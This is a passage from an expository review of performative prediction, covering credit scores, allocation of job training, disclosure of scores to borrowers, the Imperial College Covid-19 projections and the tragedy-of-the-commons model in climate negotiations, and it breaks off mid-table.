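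Newer statistical methods can also restore accuracy without reducing the effect. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) tests a method that gives a range meant to contain the true value 90 percent of the time, using real credit data and simulated borrowers who manipulate their records. A standard version fell well short of 90 percent as manipulation increased. A version retrained to allow for the manipulation stayed close to 90 percent, but its ranges were considerably wider. The retrained version reflects the uncertainty of its forecasts more accurately, but it does not stop the manipulation.

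### Training places for the unemployed

Public employment services face a similar problem when they use scores to decide who receives job training. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) discusses a simplified case based on a system in Austria. An algorithm predicts each newly unemployed person's risk of long-term unemployment, and caseworkers use the score to allocate a limited number of training places. "Hawks" want to give the places to people at moderate risk because they expect training to be wasted on those at high risk, while "doves" want to help the people at highest risk. If the hawks prevail, people with high scores receive no training and many stay unemployed, which seems to confirm both the scores and the hawks' opinion.

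The opinion may be wrong. In an earlier study of Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk workers were less likely to enter the most effective programmes, although they stood to benefit most. They estimated that giving these workers priority would narrow the gap between women's and men's prospects of finding work without increasing long-term unemployment overall. Hawks and doves could therefore have agreed on this policy, but they could not have learned that from risk scores alone.

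Endogenising the prediction does not solve this problem, because a prediction that keeps high-risk workers out of training can already be accurate. In other cases it makes matters worse. Zezulka and Genin return to the patients with asthma and pneumonia, who do well in intensive care and badly at home. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 percent die in intensive care and 30 percent at home. Doctors admit 40 percent of these patients if the predicted risk is 10 percent, 60 percent if it is 15 percent, and all of them if it is 25 percent. The only accurate prediction is then 15 percent, because admitting 60 of every 100 patients leads to

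60 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.30 = 15 deaths.

A prediction of 25 percent would be wrong by 20 points, but it would save ten of those 15 lives.

Other researchers would therefore judge a prediction partly by its consequences. Zezulka and Genin call this family of proposals "pragmatic encroachment" and reject it too. In one version, modellers should guard against the errors that would do the most damage. But which error is worse depends on the policy. A woman may miss out on a training place because her risk was overestimated if hawks are in charge, or because it was underestimated if doves are. This version also does not cover harm from predictions that come true, since those contain no error.

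A second version is steering, in which modellers adjust scores to influence decisions. In an invented example, modellers want to reduce the gap between men and women. They know that caseworkers in Graz reserve places for people at moderate risk, so they give more women there a moderate score. This works until the caseworkers notice that the scores have fallen, suspect that the true risks are higher, and start reserving places for people with low scores, who are more often men. The modellers have lost the caseworkers' trust, and the gap may widen.

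A third version trains the algorithm to recommend the allocation that best serves a chosen goal. This makes the goal explicit, but it gives people with different goals nothing to discuss. An algorithm designed to prioritize need might list the hundred neediest workers, while one designed to maximize the benefits of training might list the hundred who would gain most from it. A worker who appears only on the first list might benefit almost as much as the last person on the second, but neither list would show this.

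Zezulka and Genin trace the trouble to an ambiguity. A caseworker may take "this worker is at high risk" to mean that she will stay unemployed unless someone helps her, or that she will stay unemployed whatever anyone does. A standard forecast means neither. It gives her risk if the service treats her as it has usually treated people like her. In symbols, if Y⁰ is her outcome without training, Y¹ her outcome with it, and D is 1 if she receives training and 0 if she does not, the forecast concerns

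Y = Y¹D + Y⁰(1 − D),

which mixes the effect of training with a guess about who will get it. They recommend predicting Y⁰ and Y¹ separately. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, because only one of them can happen.

Suppose there are 100 workers at high risk, 100 at moderate risk and 100 training places. Without training, 70 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second would become long-term unemployed. If training lowers these figures to 45 and 30 percent, training the high-risk group leaves 85 people long-term unemployed, compared with 100 if the moderate-risk group is trained instead. Hawks and doves should then agree. If training lowers the figures to 65 and 20 percent, training the high-risk group leaves 105 long-term unemployed, compared with 90. The two sides still disagree, but they now know that the doves' policy would leave 15 more people long-term unemployed.

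For this reason, Zezulka and Genin want predictions to be "discourse-supportive": each side can use them to judge every option by its own values and by its opponents'. This is a strong argument for showing how outcomes depend on decisions, especially in a public service whose goals are open to debate.

The argument assumes that reporting the two predictions changes only the decision, not what would happen under each decision. Zezulka and Genin think this usually holds if the people who see the predictions do not provide the help themselves, and if the people being scored either do not see the predictions or receive them with a suitable explanation. The first condition would fail in many schools, where the teacher who reads a pupil's score also teaches the pupil. It may also fail when a caseworker both coaches job seekers and assigns them to courses.

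As with risk scores and prognoses, predicting the outcome of each option requires better data than ordinary forecasting does, and modellers have little evidence about a programme that nobody has tried. Zezulka and Genin accept that ordinary forecasts are sometimes good enough, and they leave open how often relying on them does harm.

### One set of predictions for many objectives

Kim and Perdomo reached a similar recommendation through computer science. They wanted to let decision-makers choose between accurate forecasts and better outcomes without training a new model for each goal. Their method predicts p*(x, ŷ), the probability of an outcome for a person with characteristics x if the decision-maker makes decision ŷ. Decision-makers can then use these probabilities to find the best decision for their objective.

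For example, a lender might consider three interest rates for a one-year loan of $1,000, which it loses entirely if the borrower defaults.

| Interest rate | Chance of default | Lender's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | $45 |
| 20% | 8% | $104 |
| 30% | 20% | $40 |

A lender that wants the most profit will charge 20 percent, while a public bank that wants the fewest defaults will charge 10 percent and give up $59 per loan. Both lenders can use the same table, and neither has a reason to distort the probabilities.

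In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, and a simple model can miss what matters. Suppose a course raises the chance of finding work from 30 to 70 percent for workers without qualifications, but lowers it from 70 to 30 percent for workers with qualifications because it takes time away from their search. If the two groups are the same size and a trial assigns the course at random, half of the people who take the course find work, as do half of those who don't, and half of the workers in each qualification group. A standard logistic regression that considers the course and the qualifications separately will predict 50 percent for everyone, which doesn't help decide whom to enrol. Kim and Perdomo use an example with this structure to show that fitting a model to good data is not always enough.

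Kim and Perdomo's algorithm searches for an objective and a decision rule for which the model's predicted average result differs from the result in the data. It corrects the model and repeats the search until all remaining differences are small. It also checks the decisions the model itself would recommend. This method does not require the exact probability for every person. Kim and Perdomo prove that the resulting model, which they call a performative omnipredictor, leads to nearly the best available decision for every objective on the list, even if one objective is to make an outcome more likely and another is to make it less likely.

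One assumption of the proof is that the decision may change a person's outcome but not who applies or what their records contain. This is reasonable for a forecast of graduation, since a pupil's past test scores stay the same, but it fails when borrowers manipulate their records or when high rates drive safer borrowers away. The proof also assumes that each person's outcome depends only on the decision about that person. If 100 trained workers compete for 50 jobs, training one may prevent another from getting a job, and the predictions will overstate what a large programme can achieve.

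The method in the paper also needs data from a trial that assigns decisions at random. A lender would have to charge some randomly chosen borrowers a high rate, and some who would otherwise have repaid would default. They would be harmed so that others could have better predictions, like patients whose scores a hospital withholds. Kim and Perdomo leave learning such models from ordinary records to future work.

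Letting the decision-maker choose the objective is also less attractive for a private loan than for a public training programme. The lender is the decision-maker, and in the example above it will choose a rate that causes three more defaults per hundred borrowers than the lowest rate would. Without the table, it might have charged 10 percent. A regulator with the same table could decide whether $5,900 more profit per hundred loans justifies the three extra defaults, but borrowers gain nothing from predictions that only the lender sees.

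### Telling people their own scores

Showing people their own scores might seem fairer, since they could then correct mistakes. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, tested how people react to seeing their scores. They recruited 566 people online to play the borrower in an investment game. An investor could keep 10 units of money or hand them over. If the investor handed them over, the borrower received 30 units and could repay any amount, including nothing. Each unit was worth 10 cents.

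A machine-learning model predicted from borrowers' questionnaire answers whether they would repay more than 10 units. Borrowers in the main group learned that the investor could see this prediction before investing. They then decided how much to repay under each of the two possible predictions, without knowing which one the model had made. Bauer and Gill could therefore see how the same people responded to a good score and a bad one.

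| What borrowers knew | Repaid after a good score | Repaid after a bad score |
|---|---|---|
| Investor saw the model's score | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Investor did not see it | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Investor saw human experts' score | 13.77 | 12.03 |

Borrowers in a comparison group without scores repaid 12.15 units on average. Disclosure therefore moved repayments towards the prediction. The effect was largest when an investor had seen a bad score from the model and invested anyway. Bauer and Gill suggest that the score gave borrowers an idea of what was normal, and that some took the investor's decision as a sign that repayment did not matter much. When the bad score came from human experts, borrowers repaid about as much as the comparison group, perhaps because they felt that an investor who ignored the experts really trusted them.

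The effect appeared mainly when the score was wrong. Bauer and Gill used a separate survey question to identify people who tended to return favours. When these people received a bad score, they repaid 9.49 units instead of 13.73. When people without that tendency received a good score, they repaid 12.46 units instead of 9.41. Scores that matched people's tendencies had no significant effect. As a result, the model was 19.4 percent more accurate when borrowers knew their scores, although the model had not changed. A company that retrained on these data would mistake some effects of its wrong scores for its customers' own tendencies.

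Real borrowers have more reason to repay than players in a single online game, who could gain at most $3 and faced no legal action or damage to their credit record. The survey question also correctly predicted whether people in the comparison group would repay more than 10 units only 63 percent of the time. The experiment therefore can't tell us how much disclosure would change defaults on actual loans. But it does show that disclosing a prediction can itself be performative, so exposing is not necessarily a neutral alternative to steering.

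The borrowers in the experiment saw only a single forecast about their character. A forecast such as "You are likely to default at 20 percent interest but not at 10" might affect them differently, because it attributes the risk partly to the loan. People with wrong scores have the greatest need to challenge them, and Bauer and Gill do not oppose transparency. They suggest telling people that a score is only a probability, explaining why a decision-maker overrode it, and letting people correct their data before a company calculates the score, which would prevent some wrong scores.

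### Strength and impact

Lenders and employment services still have to decide which of their models need this much attention. Fybish and Susnjak propose rating each model as low, medium or high on strength and impact. Strength is how much using the model changes the data, and impact is how much those changes matter, for better or worse. A hurricane forecast can save thousands of lives, but it rates low on both scales because it does not change the hurricane.

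The response depends on the ratings for strength and impact. If strength is low and impact is low or medium, developers need only monitor the model for outside changes. If impact is low but strength is medium or high, as with music recommendations, they can rely on automatic retraining or optimisation. If impact is high, they should redesign the model to prevent harm and avoid retraining it automatically.

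Fybish and Susnjak rate credit scoring as high on both scales because, they say, the prediction "directly causes the outcome it seeks to predict". They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective. Their causal claim is too strong, because a score affects default only through the lender's decision and the borrower's ability to pay, and the size of the effect has to be measured. In the loan example, the strength of the effect corresponds to the slope of q. With a slope of 0.6, the score can move the default rate anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. If q(p) were 0.475 + 0.05p, the rate could vary only between 47.5 and 52.5 percent, and few people would call the effect strong.

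The warning against automatic retraining is sound for this loan, since retraining raised the default rate to 50 percent. But the matrix gives no reason to prefer a score of 0 to a score of 1. Both move the default rate 30 points from its stable level, so they rate the same on strength and size of impact, even though a score of 0 prevents defaults and a score of 1 causes them. Designing the model around financial health, the recommended remedy for credit scoring, does favour the lower score, but that depends on the choice of objective, and a lender might choose profit instead.

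To assess its own model properly, a lender would have to find out how the default rate of similar borrowers changes with the interest rate. It could then show those figures to its loan officers and regulator, whichever cell of the matrix the model belonged in.

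## Pandemic models that changed the pandemic

A lender can compare thousands of borrowers to learn how interest rates affect default, but epidemiologists advising a government have only one epidemic to study. If the government acts on their warning and few people die, nobody can rerun the epidemic without the warning to check whether it was right.

The best-known warning of this kind is *Report 9*, which Neil Ferguson and his colleagues at Imperial College London released on 16 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Britain changed its strategy the same day. Philosophers have since argued about whether modellers may take credit for such effects and whether they may aim for them.

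### What the Imperial team projected

The team used CovidSim, a simulation in which individual people meet and may infect one another at home, school, work and elsewhere. The team assumed that each infected person would at first infect about 2.4 others. With no control measures, 81 percent of people in Great Britain and the United States would catch the virus. About 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, according to *Impact assessment of non pharmaceutical interventions NPIs to reduce COVID 19 mortality* (2020), a summary from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine.

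The team also projected the effect of five measures, separately and together. According to Imperial College London's press release, *COVID-19*, these included a week of isolation for people with symptoms, two weeks of quarantine for their households, and social distancing that would cut contacts outside home, school and work by three-quarters. *Scaling COVID-19 against inequalities* reports that full control measures reduced projected deaths in Great Britain to between 5,600 and 48,000, with a best estimate of 20,000. Suppression, the strictest strategy, would have to be in force for more than two-thirds of two years, according to a passage quoted in *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, an article against lockdowns.

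The figure of 510,000 rested on two conditions: the government would impose no controls, and people would not become more careful unprompted. The team itself called this combination unlikely. The second condition matters a great deal, as a rough calculation shows. In the simplest epidemic model, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the share z of the population that eventually catches the virus satisfies

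z = 1 − e^(−Rz),

where R is the number of people each case infects at the start. If R is 2.4, z is 88 percent, not far from CovidSim's 81. If people halve their contacts of their own accord and keep this up, R falls to 1.2 and z to 31 percent.

The team also made a recommendation: "Epidemic suppression is the only viable strategy at the current time." Yet they wrote in the same paper that they did "not consider the ethical or economic implications". These statements are hard to reconcile, because anyone who calls a policy the only viable one has judged its ethical and economic consequences bearable.

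### Advice, policy and behaviour

van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, argue that the Imperial model may have changed the epidemic through scientific advice, government policy and individual behaviour.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch traced how Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advised ministers in March 2020. At first SAGE listed measures and what each might achieve, without recommending a goal. By 9 March it endorsed the goal of mitigating the epidemic but left the choice of measures open. On 18 March it advised that schools had to close immediately. SAGE had first discussed the Imperial paper two days earlier. One graph compared the projected demand for critical care beds with the number available, and Birch suggests that some members may not have grasped the size of the gap until they saw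 it.

The effect on policy seems clearer. The government abandoned its earlier strategy on 16 March and adopted almost all the measures the team recommended over the following days.

We cannot measure the model's influence from timing alone. Ministers could also see hospitals filling up in northern Italy, and might have imposed the same measures a little later without the Imperial team's model. Even a short delay would have mattered. If cases were doubling every four days, for example, a week's delay would have meant about 3.4 times (2^(7/4)) as many people infected when the measures began.

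Van Basshuysen and colleagues call the effect on individual behaviour "more speculative". People decide how strictly to follow a rule and how to interpret it. For much of the pandemic, Germany allowed members of a household to meet one additional person. The rule allowed someone to meet a different friend every evening or the same friend all winter, but the virus could spread much further if the friend kept changing. A frightening projection might persuade people to keep seeing the same friend.

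Many people cut their contacts before governments told them to, and van Basshuysen and colleagues cite studies from 2020 by Andrew Friedson and colleagues and by James Sears and colleagues. But people may have been reacting to reported deaths, closures abroad or a neighbour's illness rather than to a model, and it is hard to separate these causes by studying people's movements. Van Basshuysen and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in a note. Their argument requires only that people sometimes reacted to models, which they consider uncontroversial because projections were so prominent in the news. This claim is plausible, but the size of the effect remains unknown.

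A projection can also influence how people receive the next one. In autumn 2020, SAGE called with growing urgency for a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown, and the government refused. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think doubts about the Imperial projections may have contributed to the refusal.

### Forecasts, projections and apparent errors

Some of those doubts came from confusing a projection with a forecast. A forecast is a prediction of what will happen, while a projection is an estimate of what would happen under stated conditions. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covers only forecasts, because researchers can compare them with events, while projections are much harder to assess fairly.

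The 510,000 deaths were a projection for a country that took no precautions. When Ferguson gave a figure of under 20,000 deaths with restrictions, some people accused him of backtracking, a claim that the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction (2020) examined. Both figures are consistent with the original paper because they assume different conditions. Scholarly critics can also overlook this difference. *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* describes the Imperial model as having "wildly exaggerated" outcomes such as daily deaths, but the high projections would be errors only if the conditions behind them had held. *MATHEMATICAL MODELS FOR COVID-19 PANDEMIC* gives the modellers' defence that behaviour, predictions and epidemics "co-evolve", so a dire prediction can itself lower the numbers.

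In 2021, Joseph Friedman and colleagues evaluated several international models of Covid deaths. According to van Basshuysen and colleagues, Friedman's team suggested that models based on transmission tend to overestimate it, because exponential growth rarely continues for long before governments or individuals react. *Performative Paternalism* credits Friedman's team with the stronger view that people were reacting largely to the published predictions, but van Basshuysen and colleagues present the part about predictions as their own addition. If people were reacting to the deaths around them instead, the models were wrong about behaviour but did not change it.

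Friedman and colleagues also proposed judging a policy model by the difference between its projections with and without the policy. Suppose a model projects 500 deaths without a school closure and 200 with it, when the true figures are 350 and 50. Both projections are too high by 150, but the difference between them, 300 lives saved, is correct. This test is difficult to apply because once the schools close, nobody can observe how many people would have died had they stayed open.

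The philosopher Eric Winsberg thinks other places can sometimes provide the missing comparison. In an essay for the Lex-Atlas: Covid-19 project, Winsberg points to Sweden, where a local group ran a model closely related to the Imperial one, and to American states such as Florida that used mild measures. The Imperial models appear to have been too pessimistic about both the pace of deaths and the total in such places. Defenders can answer that Swedes and Floridians also became more careful on their own. Winsberg grants that this is true but calls it "extremely convenient".

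The projection of 510,000 deaths assumed that people would not change their behaviour. No country could ever meet that condition, so no death toll could refute the projection. The condition also makes the projection less useful, because a government deciding on a lockdown needs to know what would happen without one, given the precautions people would take anyway. Compared with 510,000 deaths, full control measures that limited deaths to 20,000 would save 490,000 lives. If voluntary caution alone would have limited deaths to 200,000 (an invented figure), the same measures would save 180,000. They might still be justified, but the case for them would be much weaker.

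### Whether a model may aim to persuade

Van Basshuysen and colleagues want to judge models by their effects as well as their accuracy. They compare the epidemiologist with a doctor who tells a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years if he keeps smoking, drinking and exercising little. If the patient changes his habits and survives, nobody thinks less of the doctor. But they would praise a model for its effects only in hindsight. Modellers must not build, select or release a model for the sake of its effects, a rule they call "no wishful modelling".

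Winsberg and the health researcher Stephanie Harvard objected in 2022 that performativity "is never a legitimate purpose for a model". Winsberg explains that the public needs models to find out whether a policy does more good than harm. In his view, modellers who set out to promote a lockdown assume the answer before anyone has worked it out, and they substitute their own values for the public's. He and Harvard think scientists should instead offer accurate projections of what each policy would do.

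Both sides condemn deliberate exaggeration, but they disagree about whether an honest model may be meant to influence people. Van Basshuysen goes further on this question in *Austinian model evaluation* (2023) than he and his colleagues did in 2021. He imagines a modeller who publishes the risk of catching a disease at each level of vaccination, hoping that more people will get vaccinated. If her figures are right, they help her readers weigh the risks. She does wrong only if she exaggerates the danger. He adds that ministers weigh costs and benefits before their decision has changed anything, so its later effects cannot have distorted the calculation.

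The reply works for a simple, well-measured risk, but less well for CovidSim, which has a very large number of parameters, many poorly constrained by data. A team that favoured a lockdown could choose a pessimistic but defensible value for each one. If three inputs could each reasonably be 20 percent higher, and projected deaths rose in proportion to each, the projection would increase by 1.2³ − 1, or 73 percent, without any dishonest choice. Some commentators whom Winsberg quotes believe that the Imperial team built in worst cases to spur leaders into action. The team described its worst case as unlikely, which counts against this.

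The comparison with a doctor fits such cases poorly. *Performative Paternalism* by Ortmann points out that a doctor's patient has consented to her advice and can decide alone whether to follow it. The public did not ask the Imperial team for guidance, and a lockdown binds people who would have chosen differently. The comparison also undermines the rule it is meant to support, because a good doctor chooses her words expecting them to change the patient's habits, and van Basshuysen and colleagues forbid modellers to do the same.

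Ortmann also objects that a purpose cannot be retrospective. Nobody can decide now that a model's purpose last year was to change behaviour, just as nobody can have the goal today of going to bed early yesterday. Ortmann is right about the word "purpose", but we can still judge in hindsight whether a model did good, and Ortmann accepts that this is worthwhile.

A more practical problem is that if universities and funders reward a team because its alarming projection saved lives, the next team will have an incentive to make its own projection alarming. In later work, van Basshuysen accepts that an exaggerated warning can do more good than an accurate one when people are slow to react, but he regards such successes as flukes. A reviewer who agreed with him could welcome the lives saved and still rate the model lower for the exaggeration.

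A pandemic model can be accurate in ways other than prediction. *Contextualist model evaluation* criticises van Basshuysen and colleagues for treating prediction as such a model's only scientific merit. SAGE could have learned something true about the shortage of hospital beds from the Imperial graph even if the projected number of patients was wrong.

### Building the reaction into the model

Modellers can try to avoid the dispute by endogenising, so that the published figure already allows for people's reaction to it. Ortmann illustrates this with a simple model of incidence, the number of new cases in a given period:

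I(t) = F(t) + e.

Here F(t) stands for everything the model includes about the virus and its surroundings in period t, and e is an error term. If people react to published predictions, the model needs another term:

I(t) = F(t) + P(I(t+1)) + e.

P is the change in current cases caused by what people have heard about the next period. It is negative if a high prediction makes them more careful.

Suppose F is 900 cases every week, the error is zero, and P is −0.5 times the predicted number. Modellers who ignore the reaction predict 900 cases a week, and 450 occur. The self-consistent prediction is 600, the solution to I = 900 − 0.5I. In a real epidemic, caution also changes how many people each case infects, so its effect compounds. One case leads to about 80 new cases in the fifth round of infection if each case infects 2.4 people, but only about 2.5 if each infects 1.2.

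Ortmann worries that a model with the extra term may change behaviour in ways it does not cover, so that it would need another term, and so on. The self-consistent prediction avoids this regress as long as P is right. The greater danger is that P changes because people tire of precautions or stop trusting the experts. If they came to react only two-fifths as strongly, P would be −0.2 times the prediction, and a published figure of 600 would be followed by 780 cases. Northcott (2022), in *Pandemic modeling, good and bad*, raises a more general version of this concern, using the Imperial paper as one of two test cases. He argues that the causal relations in a pandemic are unstable across contexts, which is a reason to doubt any model that assumes they are stable.

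Epidemiologists and economists have made some progress. Van Basshuysen and colleagues cite work by Ceyhun Eksin and colleagues (2019) on how changes in behaviour bias disease forecasts, and a guide to epidemic models for economists by Christopher Avery and colleagues (2020). Ortmann reports that modellers have tried to include such feedback more rigorously in newer epidemiological models. But a model may include how people react to the number of sick neighbours and still leave out how they react to its own predictions.

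Other modellers treat behaviour as an assumption and vary it. In July 2021, when England was about to lift its remaining restrictions, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine projected the next wave of infections under several combinations of behaviour, vaccine uptake and vaccine effectiveness. *The projected effect of implementing roadmap Step 4 in England* (2021) projected that changes in behaviour would be one of the most important influences on the size of the wave. Scenarios like these show ministers how much the outcome depends on public behaviour without predicting that behaviour.

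### Modellers' own preferences

Endogenising does not make modellers neutral. In the example, publishing a forecast of 900 cases a week leads to 450, and publishing a forecast of 600 leads to 600. Modellers who choose 600 because it is accurate are also choosing 150 more cases a week and, presumably, fewer cancelled weddings and closed shops. In *Managing Performative Models* (2023), Khosrowi made the general point that the decision to endogenise selects one social outcome over another, whatever the modellers' reasons.

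Khosrowi proposed a requirement called orthogonality, under which modellers' choices in building and using a model should not depend on their views about which social outcomes are desirable. An epidemiologist who wants a lockdown and one who opposes it should choose the same values for CovidSim's uncertain parameters. This requirement covers pessimistic but defensible choices, which a ban on lying would miss. He suggests that institutions could help by separating modellers from political decision-makers more clearly, but he concedes that orthogonality is more an aspiration than a solution.

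Ortmann objects that it amounts to chosen ignorance, because modellers who have good reason to expect a prediction to change behaviour would have to act as if they did not know. They would then misrepresent the epidemic, and their decision to put scientific values above the prediction's consequences would itself be a value judgement. Ortmann concludes that scientists sometimes have to choose between effects on other people's behalf, and uses a climate policy case to argue that this can be justified even when they do not make their role explicit.

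The charge of ignorance goes too far, since orthogonality restricts how modellers may act on their preferences, not what they may know or report. Both epidemiologists could estimate P, include it in the model and report it to ministers. The charge that orthogonality involves a value judgement is harder to answer. Orthogonality requires the two epidemiologists to publish the same figure, but does not determine whether it should be 900 or 600. A health ministry could settle this by adopting a rule before an epidemic, such as always publishing the self-consistent prediction. The rule would still favour some outcomes over others, but modellers could no longer choose between them case by case.

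A strict version would also conflict with van Basshuysen's view that scientists should withhold results likely to do very serious harm. A modeller who withholds a prediction because it might start a panic is acting on her view of which outcomes are desirable. The conflict is small when almost everyone would share that view, but many people disagree about whether a lockdown is desirable.

### When publishing a projection changes it

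Projections under stated conditions seem to avoid the problem of performativity, since the modellers set out the options and the government chooses. Van Basshuysen and colleagues acknowledge that a model can move a country from one projected path to another without making either projection false. If Britain avoids 510,000 deaths by imposing controls, the projection for Britain without controls may still be correct.

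This holds only if publishing the projection doesn't change the link between condition and outcome. Ortmann uses the example of a bank to show how publication can change it. An economist correctly calculates that the bank will collapse if 10 percent of its customers withdraw their money. She repeats this on television so often that customers grow nervous, and soon withdrawals by 5 percent are enough to start a run. Her projection was true when she made it but became false once people had heard it. Ortmann leaves open whether pandemic projections are more like this or like the doctor's advice.

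They can be like either, depending on the condition. How easily the virus passes between two people who meet does not depend on any announcement, so a projection such as "if contacts fall by half, R will be 1.2" resembles the doctor's advice. But governments control contacts only through rules. A projection like "if we limit gatherings, R will be 1.2" depends on how people respond to the limit, which the projection may affect. Edeling and colleagues found in 2021 that CovidSim is particularly sensitive to the parameter for how well social distancing works.

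The following invented figures assume that R is 2.4 without precautions and falls in proportion to contacts.

| Policy | Public has not seen the projections | Public has seen them |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | Contacts down 20%, R = 1.92 | Contacts down 35%, R = 1.56 |
| Limit on gatherings | Contacts down 50%, R = 1.20 | Contacts down 60%, R = 0.96 |

Modellers who ignore the effect of publication will report that a limit on gatherings leaves R at 1.2. At that rate, 100 cases lead to about 250 in the fifth round of infection, so ministers may decide they need to close schools as well. Once the public has seen the projections, R falls to 0.96 under the limit even without school closures, and the 100 cases lead to about 80. But if people hear that the limit will be enough and cut their contacts by only 45 percent, R will be 1.32 and the epidemic will grow.

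Every projection in the table is still conditional, but the conditions now include what the government tells people as well as what it orders them to do. Ministers would need the table before deciding what to publish. Filling it in requires evidence on how people react to projections, which nobody had in March 2020. Modellers who lack that evidence can at least state how far contacts must fall, without predicting whether a particular rule will reduce them that much.

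Ministers may also have too little time to study a table. Birch argues that in a fast-moving crisis, it is acceptable for scientific advisers to tell a government what to do, as SAGE did on schools, instead of listing its options. His argument covers only advice given openly as a recommendation, so it does not justify modellers hiding a recommendation in their choice of parameters.

A conditional projection can persuade people even when their reactions do not alter it. Winsberg and Harvard, in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, discuss a projection that the biologist Carl Bergstrom posted on social media in April 2020. He calculated that a 30-day lockdown at the peak of an epidemic would reduce the share of people infected from 90 to 70 percent, and that in India this would save more than five million lives if the virus killed 2 percent of those infected. If it killed 0.5 percent, the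 low end of the range Bergstrom and a co-author used the following month, the lockdown would save about a quarter as many lives by the same calculation. The model left out hunger, lost schooling and deaths from other causes. Winsberg and Harvard warn that people could see such a model as a way to promote a lockdown, although Bergstrom had stated his conditions.

Van Basshuysen and colleagues similarly worry that the Imperial team's focus on deaths and critical care may have drawn attention away from economic and psychological harm. Lohse and Canali, whom van Basshuysen cites, argue that epidemiologists had too dominant a role in advising on Covid policy and that governments should also have listened to social scientists. A government that asked both groups for projections would still have to decide how many lost school days it would accept to prevent a death.

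## A climate model that may discourage cooperation

Game theorists who study climate negotiations model governments themselves, whereas the Imperial team modelled a virus and governments reacted to the results. Many of these theorists expect every government to keep emitting greenhouse gases whatever the others do. *Game Theory and the Self-Fulfilling Climate Tragedy* (Kopec, 2017) suggests that this model may predict failure well partly because it helps cause it.

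### Ten farmers and a pasture

The model is the tragedy of the commons, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968. People who share a resource each gain by using more of it, but all of them share the damage, so together they ruin it. Kopec illustrates this with ten farmers who graze goats on one pasture. If the pasture holds n goats in all, each goat earns its owner

e^(1 − n/10) pounds.

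One farmer's earnings then depend on her own goats and everyone else's:

| Her goats | Others keep 1 goat each | Others keep 10 goats each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1.00 | £0.0003 |
| 10 | £4.07 | £0.0012 |

In both columns, she earns more with ten goats than with one. Her income from k goats when the others keep s is k·e^(1 − (k + s)/10), which peaks at k = 10 whatever s is. The same is true for each of the other farmers. The ten of them would earn £10 between them if they kept one goat each, but only about a penny between them if they kept ten each.

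A country that burns coal gets cheap energy, while the whole world shares the harm. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, expressed "high confidence" in 2014 that climate change is a tragedy of the commons. Hardin thought that an authority could prevent such tragedies by limiting use of the resource or dividing it into private property, but no authority can do either for the atmosphere. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found communities that managed shared resources without being forced to. Kopec argues that the conditions Ostrom and her colleagues identified for such cooperation, such as cheap monitoring and close ties among users, do not hold for greenhouse gases. Years of failed talks seemed to confirm the model. At the Warsaw conference in 2013, for example, a coalition of developing countries walked out.

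### How much evidence there is for the effect

Kopec draws on MacKenzie's history of the Black–Scholes formula to list five features that self-fulfilling economic models tend to share:

- they rest on idealised assumptions that are false
- they look scientifically respectable
- they are simple but seem to explain a great deal
- even people who reject them have reason to use them
- people's actions can make the false assumptions truer

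Kopec finds all five in the tragedy model. The model assumes that countries always want more economic output, although they sometimes pass regulations they know will reduce it. A negotiator who doubts the model may still expect other delegations to follow it, and so plan for them to cheat. Kopec also thinks countries came to care more about output as the model spread.

A farmer on Kopec's pasture does best with ten goats even if she expects her neighbours to keep one each, so a forecast that they will overgraze gives her no new reason to overgraze. A model of this kind can be self-fulfilling only if it changes what governments want, or if their real situation is less hopeless than the one in the model and the model leads them to misjudge it.

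Kopec's evidence that models change people comes mostly from economics students. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Economics students propose more lopsided splits than other students do, and accept them more often. As in the earlier experiments on shared goods, this may be because selfish people are more likely to study economics. Kopec also cites evidence that teams behave less altruistically than individuals, so a delegation may have less altruism for a model to reduce than a student does.

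He also counted the articles that cite Hardin and mention climate change. There were 84 before the Rio Earth Summit of 1992 and 6,820 between then and 2015, an 81-fold increase, while all articles citing Hardin increased about 12-fold. Scholars clearly took up the model. But climate change research of every kind grew enormously in those years, and a citation doesn't show that a negotiator read the article.

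Kopec acknowledges that a proper case would require interviews with leaders and negotiators, and he claims only that an effect is likely. Even this seems too strong, because the five features show how the tragedy model could affect negotiations but not how much it did. The model could also encourage cooperation. The IPCC used it to argue that countries will not limit climate change effectively if each pursues its own interest, which many readers would take as a reason to sign a treaty.

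The record of the talks can't settle the question either. Kopec reads the 2015 Paris agreement as a possible sign that the model was losing its influence. But if failed talks count as evidence of the effect and successful ones as evidence that it is fading, no outcome of the talks could be evidence against the effect.

The closest to a direct test is a 2004 experiment by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross. People played the same game under two names, and cooperated much more when it was called the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Wall Street Game". So a label can change behaviour, at least in a short game, but climate negotiators have instructions from their governments and months to work out what an agreement would cost. Researchers could test this more directly by briefing officials with different models before a simulated negotiation.

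### Other models of the same failure

Ortmann and Veit (2023), in *Theory Roulette*, share Kopec's worry but disagree with his first remedy, which is to remind people that the tragedy model makes false assumptions. Every model makes false assumptions and can still be useful. A subway map distorts distances, for example, but passengers can still use it to reach the right station. Ortmann and Veit start instead from underdetermination, which occurs when the evidence fits several incompatible theories.

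Their main alternative to the tragedy of the commons is the stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or smaller prey alone. The table shows invented payoffs for one of two countries in each game, and the games differ in only one number.

| Game | This country's choice | Other country cuts emissions | Other country keeps emitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tragedy | Cut | 3 | 0 |
| Tragedy | Emit | 4 | 1 |
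| Stag hunt | Cut | 3 | 0 |
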